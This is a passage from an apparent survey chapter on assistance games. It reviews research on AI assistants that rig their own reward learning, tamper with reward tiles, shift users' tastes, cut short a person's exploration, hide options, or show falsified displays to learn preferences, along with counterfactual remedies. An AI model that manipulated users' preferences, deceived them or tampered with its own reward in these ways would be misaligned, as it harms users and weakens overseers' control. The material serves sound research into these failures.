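In the running example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and treating the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child with the banker's reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child with the doctor's. The child always learns by this rule, but the rule's properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

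Suppose the child believes that the parents agree and are equally likely to favour either career. The process is then uninfluenceable, because the answer is already settled and asking either parent reveals it.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the answer is banker half the time, so the process is unriggable, but it is still influenceable. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banker, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of doctor. If the environment alone determined the career, the same environment would have to determine banker in the first case and doctor in the second. No η can satisfy both requirements, so the choice of parent helps to settle the career.

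Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor. The process is riggable, and the child asks the mother and earns 10 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this is hardly learning, since the child decides the career by choosing which parent to ask.

A rigging agent may even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child now loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career follows. Under the banker's reward function, asking the mother is worth 9 and asking the father is worth 10. Under the doctor's, asking the mother is worth 0 and asking the father is worth 1. Asking the father is better under both. The child still asks the mother, because asking her and becoming a banker is worth 9, while asking the father and becoming a doctor is worth 1.

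Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never gives up reward in this way. They also prove that every riggable process has a relabelling under which the best policy does. A relabelling swaps the candidate reward functions for others but leaves the structure of the learning unchanged. Whether a particular rigging agent gives up reward in this way therefore depends on its candidate reward functions.

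Unriggable learning can also go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or as black, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Whether or not it does this, it has a one-half chance of ending up with a reward for white winning, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

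The same thing could happen with dinners. Suppose a weekly delivery brings the ingredients for either curry or custard, with equal chances, and the assistant must cook whatever arrives. The user is also equally likely to want either one that week, independently of the delivery. Her taste matches the delivery half the time, so the assistant earns 4.5 on average. Now suppose the assistant can arrange in advance for her to see appetizing pictures of whatever the delivery contains, and that these determine what she wants. It then earns 9. She still wants curry in half of all weeks, so anyone who checked only her average tastes would find no influence.

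Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. The counterpart may need a larger set of possible environments, but it assigns observations the same probabilities and gives the same expected reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. Its reward functions can be strange. For example, when the parents answer independently and both would say "banker", the child's reward function in the counterpart is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

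The theorem also applies to the chess agent, so its swap is still the best move under some uninfluenceable process. An uninfluenceable process therefore keeps the agent from altering its target, but the target may be one that nobody would have chosen.

### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career example on a grid of 12 squares. The money is one step north of the agent and the stethoscope one step south, while the father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The agent loses 0.1 reward each turn. An agent that asks neither parent keeps an even mixture of the two reward functions. The agents learned by trial and error, with 1,000 runs for each setup.

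The experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared a standard agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, with a "counterfactual" agent, which pursues the career the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her.

| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent's best policy | Reward it assigns itself | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
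|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Each answers independently | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and does as she says: 5.0 |
| They agree, either way | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | The same: 5.2 |

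When the parents disagree and the standard agent knows this, it still walks to the mother to hear what it already knows, because the banker's reward function counts only after that visit. The walk lowers its score by 0.4 points.

Avoiding the question is a worse problem. When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent could predict the answer, but hearing it would replace an even mixture of reward functions, under which the money is worth 5, with one under which the best outcome is worth 1. In an honest assistance game, a free answer never lowers the expected reward. Here it does, because asking would always move the probability of banker from one half to zero. An assistant whose learning process can be rigged could therefore gain by leaving a person's wishes unspoken, as well as by influencing what she says.

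These simulations confirm the theorems' implications in one small example, where the experimenters decided what counted as correct. They do not show how often real systems behave like this.

### Learning what someone would have wanted

The counterfactual agent is one case of a general remedy, which is to define an agent's goal so that the agent cannot influence it. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. An agent that must maximise the reward function someone put in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again cannot influence it, because nothing it puts in the envelope changes what would have been there without it.

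To apply the remedy to any learning process, the designer first chooses a fixed default policy, such as staying switched off. For each possible environment, the designer then works out which histories the default policy would have produced and what the original process would have concluded from them. Those conclusions give the η needed to meet the definition of uninfluenceable.

An assistant scored this way gains nothing by changing its user's tastes. If she would have loved custard without the assistant, curry scores 0 however much she now enjoys it. The initial reward uses her tastes as they were when the assistant arrived, whereas the counterfactual score uses the tastes she would have developed without it, including any changes from making new friends or moving to new places.

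*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks at first. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the mistake, or step on tiles that flip the reward for each object. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to set both rewards to their highest value and collects everything. The counterfactual agent predicts that if it had gone straight to the user and stayed there, its reward function would have favoured diamonds, so it collects diamonds. With this approach, the designer doesn't have to specify how behaviour depends on θ, but the agent must be able to learn how the user makes corrections, and the causal mechanisms behind those corrections must work the same way in the actual world and the imagined one.

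### Could anyone build this for real people?

Someone would first have to choose the default. Kanwal and Tran argue that the right one depends on the context, even though doing nothing may seem neutral. Minimal intervention may suit some settings, but in education the better comparison may be with a human tutor. A good teacher would change pupils' taste in books at least somewhat. Each default gives the assistant a different target, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another.

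Even with an agreed default, nobody can observe what a particular person would have wanted under it. Suppose a company withholds its dinner assistant from a random group of 100 customers, and 40 of them prefer curry. Among 100 similar customers who have the assistant, 70 prefer curry. The assistant seems to have shifted about 30 people towards curry, but the company can't tell which ones. If it shifted nobody the other way, someone who now prefers curry has a 40 in 70, or 57%, chance of having preferred it without the assistant. By the dish values used earlier, curry is worth 5.7 on average to that person, custard 3.4 and bread 6. An assistant that maximised the counterfactual reward with only this information would serve bread to all 70 people who now want curry.

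Records of what each customer ordered before she had the assistant would improve the estimate, but they would become less useful over time. If nearly everyone used an assistant, no unaffected group would be left for comparison.

Real changes of mind are also a problem. The paper on reward tampering notes that a counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the default. If the assistant suggests okra and she finds that she loves it, the assistant gets no reward for okra, because she would never have tried it otherwise. The remedy treats a preference the assistant helped her discover the same way as one it instilled.

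An uninfluenceable learning process also doesn't protect a person from being changed by accident. Carroll and colleagues call a setting "uninfluenceable" if a person's preferences evolve in the same way whatever the assistant does. Armstrong and colleagues apply the word to the learning process, which can be uninfluenceable even when the person is easily swayed. If a counterfactual assistant's cooking happened to put a custard lover off custard, the assistant would keep serving her custard.

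The remedy also makes it harder to keep people in control. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process would therefore have to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The reward-tampering paper proposes a compromise, in which the agent pursues a counterfactual target but plans as if its learning rule will never change. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from replacing the rule if the target proves wrong.

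Counterfactual learning looks most feasible where the default is concrete, the period is short and the target is a group average. A news feed might qualify if chronological order were the default and a random group of readers received it. To learn one person's tastes over many years, the assistant would have to guess how that person's life would have gone under the default.

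## Cutting short a person's exploration

People often find out what they like by trying things. An assistant that decides what a person tries therefore affects what she finds out, even when it cannot change her tastes. For example, if it keeps steering her back to the dishes she already asks for, she may never learn that she would have preferred something else.

### Helping someone who is still learning

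Chan and colleagues study this with a model they call the assistive multi-armed bandit. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, a player chooses again and again among several options, or "arms" (the name comes from the levers of slot machines), and learns what an arm pays only by pulling it. The assistive version puts an assistant between the player and the arms. Each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an arm, going by the payoffs she has received so far.
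2. The assistant sees her request and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. She sees which arm the assistant pulled and what it paid. The assistant does not see the payoff.

In dinner terms, the person names a dish, the assistant cooks that dish or another, and only she knows how it tasted. Her tastes are fixed, and the assistant tries to maximize her total enjoyment. Its success is measured by regret, the enjoyment lost compared with serving her the best dish every time.

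An assistant that copies every request does exactly as well as the person would alone. An assistant can easily do better if she already knows her tastes and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing. By serving whatever she has requested most often, it keeps its total expected regret below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. No assistant can guarantee this if she is still learning. For some sets of arms, even a player who sees every payoff has regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the assistant sees less than she does.

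An assistant can serve a person badly if it assumes she already knows what she likes when she is still learning. Suppose pasta is always worth 0.5 to her, while a new curry is worth 1 on 70% of evenings and 0 on the others. Curry is better by 0.2 on average. She starts with curry and afterwards asks for whichever dish has the better average so far. If the first curry is a bad one, which happens 30% of the time, she asks for pasta from then on. The assistant keeps getting requests for pasta and serves it, so she loses an average of 0.2 an evening. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a "greedy" learner of this kind has an assistant that serves her most frequent request.

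A greedy learner could make the same mistake alone, so the assistant has only failed to prevent it. The assistant does more damage to a person who explores. Suppose she picks a dish at random one evening in ten. Alone, she would return to curry about one evening in twenty and eventually discover that she prefers it. But the assistant treats each of these rare requests as a slip and serves pasta, so she never gets the evidence that would change her mind.

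The remedy is for the assistant to explore on her behalf. It serves each dish on some evenings regardless of what she asks for, does so less often over time, and otherwise serves her most frequent request. If she asks for the dish with the best average so far more often than any other, the share of evenings spent on worse dishes shrinks to zero.

### What the simulations found

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people, in games with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gave 1 point with a fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1 at the start of the game, and otherwise gave nothing. The simulated person followed one of five learning rules. The assistant was a neural network trained with one rule and then tested with each of the others. The table gives the average change in a person's total points, compared with playing alone, for three of the assumptions an assistant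 might make.

| How the person learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes she already knows her tastes | Assistant assumes she follows the rule in the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, but a random one 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Stays after a payoff, switches at random after none | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
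| Favours arms that could plausibly be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Plans almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

When the assistant assumed that the person already knew her tastes, she did worse than with no assistant under four of the five rules for how she chose. The person who explored at random one time in ten lost the most, as one would expect if the assistant was overriding her experiments. The near-perfect planner lost points even when the assistant had the right model of her, because she had almost nothing to gain and the training was only approximate.

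An assistant that modelled learning, but the wrong kind, usually did less harm. The one trained on the random explorer helped all four imperfect learners. However, the random explorer herself lost points with every assistant trained on another rule, so it is not enough for a designer to know that people learn. The simulated rules are also far simpler than real people, and in these games only what the person has learned carries over from one round to the next.

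For three of the five rules, after only five choices, an assistant that wrongly assumed the person knew her own tastes had a worse estimate of the payoffs than its starting guess.

In a variant of the game, the assistant moves first in each round and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. The trained assistant first pulls all the arms about equally often, so that she gets a good idea of how rewarding each one is. Then it lets her choose and observes her picks. For the remaining rounds, it pulls the arm it has identified as her favourite. An assistant trained with a person who already knows her tastes skips the exploring phase. Even the assistant that does explore eventually ends her exploration, which is right when her tastes are fixed and only a few rounds are left. But if her tastes could drift, it would by then have stopped watching for the change.

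### Why some people are easier to help

The assistant learns only from requests, so a person is easier to help if her requests reveal more. Staying with an arm after a reward and switching after none is a poor rule for a person playing alone, since she keeps wasting a fixed share of rounds on worse arms. It works very well with an assistant, because each request shows whether the last arm gave a reward. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then match the best possible single player. In the simulations, the pair's regret was 3.5 points over 50 rounds, against 3.2 for the best rule without help.

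They also prove that, to pick the best of N arms with an error rate of at most f, the assistant needs her requests to carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. With 16 arms and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits. Consistent with this, the more a person's first five choices revealed about the best arm in the simulations, the lower the regret with assistance, with a correlation of −0.82. People who chose less randomly were generally easier to help.

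In this model the assistant can't change how she chooses. If it could, it would gain by making her choices more predictable, even without changing θ. This need not hurt her as long as the assistant does the exploring. But she would lose the habit of trying things and would depend on the assistant to keep exploring well.

Researchers have already made people's choices easier to interpret on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short clips of a vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching a goal. An algorithm that learns from such comparisons might assume that people prefer the clip with more points, or the clip with fewer bad decisions. These rules can favor different clips when one vehicle stops for coins while the other heads for the goal. Showing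 people the relevant calculation, or training them in one of the rules, brought their answers close to that rule. Rewording the question helped only in some cases. When people had to apply a trained rule to a new task, conformity disappeared for one of the two rules, perhaps because the work was tiring.

The aim was to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Because the task set the value of everything, the studies can't show whether similar training would leave a person's own tastes unchanged.

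### How far ahead the assistant looks

An assistant that plans only a short way ahead may keep a person from trying something new, even if it has a perfect model of how she learns. Suppose a familiar dish is worth 0.5 a night. A new dish is worth either 0.7 or 0, with equal chances, and the first try reveals which. Over n nights, the familiar dish is worth 0.5n. Trying the new one is worth 0.35 on average on the first night and 0.6 on each later night, because she keeps it if it is good and goes back to the familiar dish if it is not. The total is 0.6n − 0.25, which exceeds 0.5n when n is at least 3.

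An assistant that looks two nights ahead will therefore refuse the trial. If it plans afresh every evening, it will refuse every time for the same reason. Over a year she misses about 36 points on average, although no single refusal loses her many points over the two nights the assistant considers.

A longer horizon doesn't help if the assistant is scored on the wrong thing. The assistant in the earlier example gets a point for each order it predicts correctly. If she never tries the new dish, it is always right. If she does try it, her next request is equally likely to be for either dish, so the assistant loses half a point on average and can't make it up later. So it scores highest by blocking the trial, however many nights remain.

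Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, found the same effect of impatience when an algorithm chooses which medical tests a doctor uses, with the sole goal of making her predictions accurate. In their example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the diagnosis, but the doctor gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. For a single patient, she does best without the most informative test, because she gives it far too much weight. Her error is 0.0925 without that test and 0.2525 with all three.

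Suppose she now learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, she makes an error of 0.2525 on the first patient and none afterwards. With only the two she already reads fairly well, her error stays at 0.09 for every patient, because she never learns the true weight of the one she misreads. The full set therefore gives a lower total error only once she sees at least three patients.

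They prove that in their model some optimal plan always uses the same tests for every patient. An impatient algorithm therefore has no reason to introduce the better test later, when the doctor is more experienced, and can keep her on the familiar ones for good.

How patient the algorithm needs to be depends on how fast the doctor learns. Noti and colleagues give a second example with an informative test, which the doctor badly misreads, and a weaker one that she reads better. If she corrects herself fully after one use, the informative test is the right choice once the algorithm expects to work with her for about 2.5 patients on average. If each use closes only a tenth of the gap between her belief and the truth, their formula gives about nine patients. The algorithm is therefore less likely to choose the informative test for a doctor who learns slowly.

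Assistants that make suggestions face a similar choice. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study an assistant that proposes changes to a design, such as a piece of code, which the user accepts or rejects. Larger changes take more effort to check. The probability that she accepts is

σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, ΔV is how much better the proposal is for her, g(d) is the burden of checking a change of size d, ρ is how much that burden weighs with her, and κ is how sharply she responds to the balance. In one of their examples a change of size d is worth d to her and weighs d²/2. She is most likely to accept a change of size 1, which she takes 62% of the time. The proposal that reveals most about ρ has a size of about 3, and she accepts it only about one time in six.

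An assistant that tries to get its suggestions accepted would stay close to what a person already has and never find out how large a change they would consider. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, which involved no real users, a planner that looked two steps ahead beat one that looked one step ahead when the effort of checking was the main obstacle.

### When trying something makes a person harder to please

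So far, her tastes have been fixed, and patience has always been a reason to try the new dish. That can change if trying a dish alters what she likes. Suppose the familiar dish is a vegetable curry and the new one a fish curry, with the same values as before. If she hates the fish curry, it puts her off curry in general, and the value of the vegetable curry falls permanently from 0.5 to 0.2.

After the trial she earns either 0.7 or 0.2 a night, an average of 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 she started with. The table compares the expected totals.

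| Nights | Familiar dish only | Trial, fixed tastes | Trial, a bad one spoils the familiar dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.75 | 4.40 |

With these numbers, the spoiled trial never catches up, so an assistant that adds up her enjoyment, judged each night by her tastes at the time, will never allow it. Carroll and colleagues call this total real-time reward. If a bad fish curry lowered her enjoyment of the familiar dish only to 0.4, or if she had a 70% chance of liking the fish, the trial would raise her expected total over enough nights.

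If the assistant instead scored by the tastes she had at the start, it would keep counting the vegetable curry as worth 0.5 whatever happened, and would allow the trial if there were three or more nights. Over ten nights it would expect 5.75 points, while she would get 4.4 points of enjoyment on average.

Good experiences can have the same effect. Suppose a cheap wine is worth 0.5 to her and a better one, which the shop stocks only half the time, is worth 0.7. Once she has tasted the better wine, the cheap one is worth only 0.2 to her, so her later evenings average 0.45 instead of 0.5. Serving the better wine is still worthwhile if the assistant counts fewer than five evenings, but if it counts six or more, it does better by never serving it. Here a longer horizon leads the assistant to cut her exploration short.

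*Emotionally Numb* (Rocklage, Rucker and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that people tend to feel less intense emotion about something they enjoy as they become experts in it. The paper used 6 million observations of more than 700,000 consumers. Weaker emotion is not the same as a lower reward, but a system that measures reward by how strongly people react would record a fall, and could gain by keeping them beginners.

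Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but if he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life. If the assistant adds up how he feels about each day as it comes, and expects the dislike to outweigh everything else, it has a reason never to encourage him, even though this would fail him by the standards he holds now.

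### A seller who decides what a customer learns

What people will pay a seller depends on what they think they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a customer who has fixed tastes but does not know them, and a provider that chooses what she experiences. The provider offers bundles, such as a plate of two dishes, a playlist or a software suite. After each one, the customer notes how much she enjoyed the whole bundle and updates her estimate of how much she likes each part, using least squares, a standard statistical method.

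Suppose curry and custard are both worth 1 to her, but she believes that curry is worth 0.8 and custard 1.2. The provider serves plates that are half curry and half custard. Her two mistakes cancel, so she expects each plate to be worth 1, and on average it is. However many plates she eats, on average she has no reason to revise her estimates. If she ate each dish alone, she would soon notice both mistakes. According to Della Lena and colleagues, she would learn fastest by eating single dishes in equal numbers, and any bundling slows her down.

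A provider that knows nothing about her mistakes can still control how fast she corrects them if it has a record of what she has eaten. Say she has had curry alone once, custard alone once and the two together twice. If her enjoyment of a meal varies at random with a variance of 1, the expected squared errors in her two estimates add up to 1.2. Another mixed plate lowers the total only to 1.17, because it mostly repeats what she has already experienced. Curry alone lowers it to 0.88. A plate with more curry than usual and correspondingly less custard, which goes against the usual pairing, lowers it to 0.70.

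Della Lena and colleagues prove that repeating the most common combination is the most effective way to slow a person's learning without knowing her tastes. Recommender systems do something similar when they favour items that are already popular, and they would slow people's discovery of their own tastes even if nobody had designed them to.

Whether a seller wants a customer to learn her own tastes depends on whether she would pay more while mistaken or once she knew the truth. Suppose she believes custard is worth 9 to her when it is really worth 6, and believes curry is worth 5 when it is really worth 8. Neither costs anything to make. If later sales matter enough and her enjoyment is a clear enough signal of what a dish is worth to her, a monopolist does best to keep her from discovering the mistake and go on selling her custard for 9. She loses 3 on every dish, while the seller earns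 only 1 more than it would by selling her curry for 8, so together they are worse off by 2. If she believed custard was worth only 7, the seller would do better to help her discover that she likes curry more.

The problem here comes from the score. An assistance game would count the 6 and the 8 that she actually experiences, so an assistant with the same power over her menu would help her discover curry in both cases. Della Lena and colleagues support the model with theorems and illustrate it with film earnings, but they do not present the illustration as a test of the theory.

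### Agents that keep a partner's behaviour steady

A person who is exploring also behaves differently from one day to the next, which makes her harder to work with. Robotics researchers have trained agents to remove this difficulty by getting the partner to settle down. The method of Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, writes the predictability incentive directly into the reward:

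(1 − β) × task reward − β × distance between the partner's last two strategies.

The weight β sets how much stability counts. The partner keeps one strategy within an encounter and may switch before the next, depending on how the agent behaved. The agent cannot see the strategy and has to infer it from the previous encounter.

In a simulated driving task, the agent drives a fast car that has to pass a slow one before a hazard in the middle lane. If the agent moves left early enough, the slow driver learns to move right in the next encounter. Otherwise, the slow driver tries to cut the agent off by taking the lane it used last time. Only the agent with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision. In another task, a speaker tells the agent where to go but switches to a new code unless the agent makes a detour to pass close by. The agent with the stability reward learned the detour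 after about 250 encounters and kept to it. An otherwise similar agent without that reward found the detour after about 1,250 encounters and then gave it up, because the detour lowered its task reward at first.

The researchers also trained an agent that could see the partner's strategy. In two of the seven tasks, it did as well as the stabilising agent without needing to keep that strategy stable. The value-of-information argument predicts this, because an agent that already knows its partner's strategy gains nothing from making that strategy more predictable.

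Wang and colleagues note that stabilising a partner's strategy should not reduce the agent's long-run reward if the agent can hold the partner to a strategy at least as good for the agent as any other. That condition does not depend on what the partner wants. In an assistance game the two share a reward, so a strategy that is best for the agent is also best for the person, but this protects her only if she already knows which of her strategies serves her best. If she is still finding out, holding her to one strategy prevents her from learning what she would have discovered by trying others. The partners in Wang and colleagues' experiments all followed simple programmed rules.

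*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), a forerunner, trains an agent to maximise its reward over many encounters, with no stability term. The agent learns to steer its partner towards strategies that increase the agent's own reward. In the paper's driving example, a self-driving car first earns the trust of a speeding driver so that it can later slow him down near traffic or roadworks. This makes the driver more predictable and easier to work with, and most people would welcome the result.

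Later work with people suggests that such influence tends to fade. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), each participant met the same robot 30 times. Participants' ratings of how predictable the robot was, and of how much they had changed their own behaviour, differed significantly between robots. The paper interprets a low predictability rating as a sign that a robot could keep its influence. According to *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), planners that ignore how people adapt perform worse over repeated encounters, while earlier methods preserved their influence by making the robot deliberately unpredictable, which somewhat reduced trust. Acting unpredictably may therefore help a robot make its partner's behaviour steadier.

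### When holding someone back helps her

Sometimes an assistant is right to cut exploration short. Noti and colleagues give the example of a doctor in an emergency, who should use the tests she already understands even if she could learn better ones. The same is true when few rounds remain, or when a trial does lasting harm. The numbers in the curry example could also apply to a first cigarette, which has some chance of being pleasurable and some chance of making everything else a little worse.

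These rewards could also describe a student's first year away from home, after which her old town seems dull. Most people would want the assistant to discourage the cigarette and leave the student alone, so the rewards alone cannot determine whether it should intervene, as Carroll and colleagues found for influence in general.

A designer can find out why an assistant stops a person from trying something new by changing one thing at a time. If the assistant allows the trial once it plans further ahead, its planning horizon was too short. If it allows the trial once it has a model of how the person learns, it had been treating their experiments as mistakes. If it still refuses with a long horizon and a good model, its score probably rewards something other than the person's enjoyment, such as their spending or how well the assistant predicts them, or it expects the experience to leave them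 harder to please. An assistant that refuses because of this expectation may be protecting the person or depriving them, and the designer can't tell which by improving the model or lengthening the horizon.

The assistant could tell her the odds and let her choose. In the curry example, it would tell her that she has an even chance of a better dish and an even chance of going off curry altogether. She might accept lower average enjoyment to find out, though neither way of adding up her enjoyment counts finding out as a benefit. But the assistant has a reason to tell her the odds only if its score gives some weight to her decision.

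## Narrowing what a person can choose or see

An assistant can sometimes raise its score by giving a person fewer options, even if she knows exactly what she likes and her preferences won't change. People make mistakes, and having fewer options leaves fewer ways to choose badly. Someone who always picked her best option could ignore the others, so extra options would never make her worse off.

### One dish fewer

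Suppose three dishes are worth 2, 1 and 1 to the diner, and she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Her favourite has a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 and each of the others has a weight of e ≈ 2.72, so she orders her favourite 58% of the time and her dinner is worth 1.58 on average. If the assistant removes one of the other dishes from the menu, she orders her favourite 73% of the time and the average rises to 1.73, although she enjoys each dish only as much as before.

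If the assistant removes her favourite by mistake, she is left with two dishes worth 1 each. If the probability of that mistake is p, removing a dish is worth 1.73(1 − p) + p on average, which exceeds the full menu's 1.58 only if p is below about 21%. An assistant that knew nothing about her tastes would remove her favourite a third of the time, so it should leave the menu alone.

The limit on p is lower for someone who chooses well. With β = 3 she orders her favourite from the full menu 91% of the time, and removing a dish helps her only if p is below about 4.5%. An assistant that wrongly assumed β = 1 would still remove a dish when p was 20%, which would leave her about 0.15 worse off per dinner.

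The assistant could also serve a single dish without asking. Suppose it gives one dish a probability q of being her favourite and splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two. It does best to leave the menu whole if q is below 58% and to serve its guess if q is higher, because at 58% its guess is as reliable as her own choice from the full menu. Removing just one dish is best when the assistant can rule that dish out but can't tell which of the other two she prefers. If it gives those two equal chances, the shorter menu is worth 1.73, the full menu 1.58 and a guess 1.5.

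### Hiding information

An assistant can also change what a person sees without changing her actual options. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* defines an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given her strictly more information.

An assistant that shares a person's reward often has a reason to be open with her. In one example, the assistant installs some software, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. If the assistant leaves the error log off, her best choice is not to run the experiment, which earns 0. If it turns the log on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked and earns 0.5 on average. So the assistant turns the log on, even though she may then see that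 its installation failed.

The paper identifies three situations in which hiding information does help. In the first, the assistant knows something but can't send her a message. For example, she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software that lets programs use graphics chips. Only the assistant knows which versions work with the rest of her software, and it can delete the others from the list. If two of six available versions work, a random pick from the full list succeeds a third of the time, while any pick from a list of those two succeeds. In this game, every optimal pair of strategies requires the assistant to delete entries.

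This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private knowledge, or if it can simply tell her what it knows. The paper proves both results but adds that messages take time and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other.

Whether the shorter list gives her less information depends on what she knows about the assistant. She has lost information if she knows only that some entries are missing. But if she knows that the assistant deletes exactly the versions that won't work, she can learn from the shorter list both which versions are available and which are compatible. The paper proves that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, as judged by someone who knows that policy.

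The assistant may also falsify what she sees to find out what she wants. In the paper's example, she picks one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Today both computers have ordinary processors, so if the assistant showed them accurately, her choice would reveal only which brand she likes. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers, and the assistant can use that to pick a computer for her next job. The wrong type would lose her 10 points on that job, while a poor pick today loses her at most 1. Similarly, a dinner assistant might list a curry when the kitchen has only pasta, to see whether she would order it.

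This works because she takes the display at face value and picks whatever is best for her right now. The assistant would not need to do this if she used her choice as a code, for example by taking the first computer whenever she preferred graphics machines, but few people would think of that. It also would not need to if the two could exchange messages freely. Letting only the assistant send messages would not be enough, because she has the information it lacks.

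Finally, the assistant may leave out detail to make a choice easier for someone who makes mistakes. Suppose a command has two settings. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. She can learn which setting is better and by how much from a long manual, or only which is better from a short summary. With β = 1, she gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. When she learns from the manual that the difference is only 1, she picks the worse setting 27% of the time. With the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and picks the worse setting less than 2% of the time.

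Neither side has any private information here, so the condition that removes the first incentive does not remove this one. The advantage of the summary shrinks towards zero as she gets closer to choosing perfectly. If she is careless enough, with β below about 0.77, the manual is better, because she then makes many mistakes even when 7 points are at stake, and knowing the stakes helps her.

The result follows from the Boltzmann model, in which people take less care when less is at stake. The paper includes no test of it on real people.

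### How private knowledge strengthens the incentive

In the paper's simulated game, a person chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. She sees only the first quality, and the assistant sees the second quality of some products. The assistant cannot tell her what it sees, but it can hide products. Its best policy is to hide the ones with the lowest second quality, counting any second quality it cannot see as 0.5.

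The averages are easy to work out for a person who always takes the visible product with the highest first quality.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees nothing | Assistant sees all five second qualities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't, each product it hides lowers the value of her choice. If it sees all the second qualities, it does best by hiding two or three products. Hiding four means choosing for her, so nothing she knows affects the choice.

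The paper's simulations, with 30,000 trials for each setting, show the same pattern for a Boltzmann-rational person. The more the assistant could see, the more products it did best to hide, up to a point. In another test, the assistant saw the second quality of two products, and the researchers varied how well the person chose. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four products, which meant making the choice itself, although it knew less than she did. As she chose better, hiding products lost more useful knowledge.

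### Proposals that a person can check

An assistant that proposes changes, such as edits to a document, also decides what a person sees. Zhu and colleagues tested several ways of choosing proposals on simulated users, using a model in which larger changes are harder to check. In their test, a corridor starts with two shared steps and then splits into four branches of four steps each. The user wants to reach the end of one branch, but the assistant doesn't know which one and can make five proposals.

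When checking was hard, the two-step planner got the user to the right place in 51.5% of 200 runs, compared with 21.5% for the best one-step planner. Two simpler assistants never succeeded. One always proposed the most valuable change, and the other proposed the most valuable change within a fixed distance, so limiting proposals to small changes did not help by itself.

A second task shows that the gain came from planning for what the assistant would learn from the user's first answer. The assistant can make two proposals. It can start with one of two finished designs, or with a halfway step that the user will probably accept only if it leads to the design she prefers. The two-step planner always started with the halfway step and succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for the one-step planner. A planner that also planned two steps ahead, but did not account for what it would learn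 from the first answer, succeeded 55.5% of the time.

The halfway step serves the same purpose as the false display in the computer example, but she really does get it if she accepts. The simulated users followed the response rule that the planner assumed, so the planner would probably do worse with real people.

### When filtering helps and when it harms

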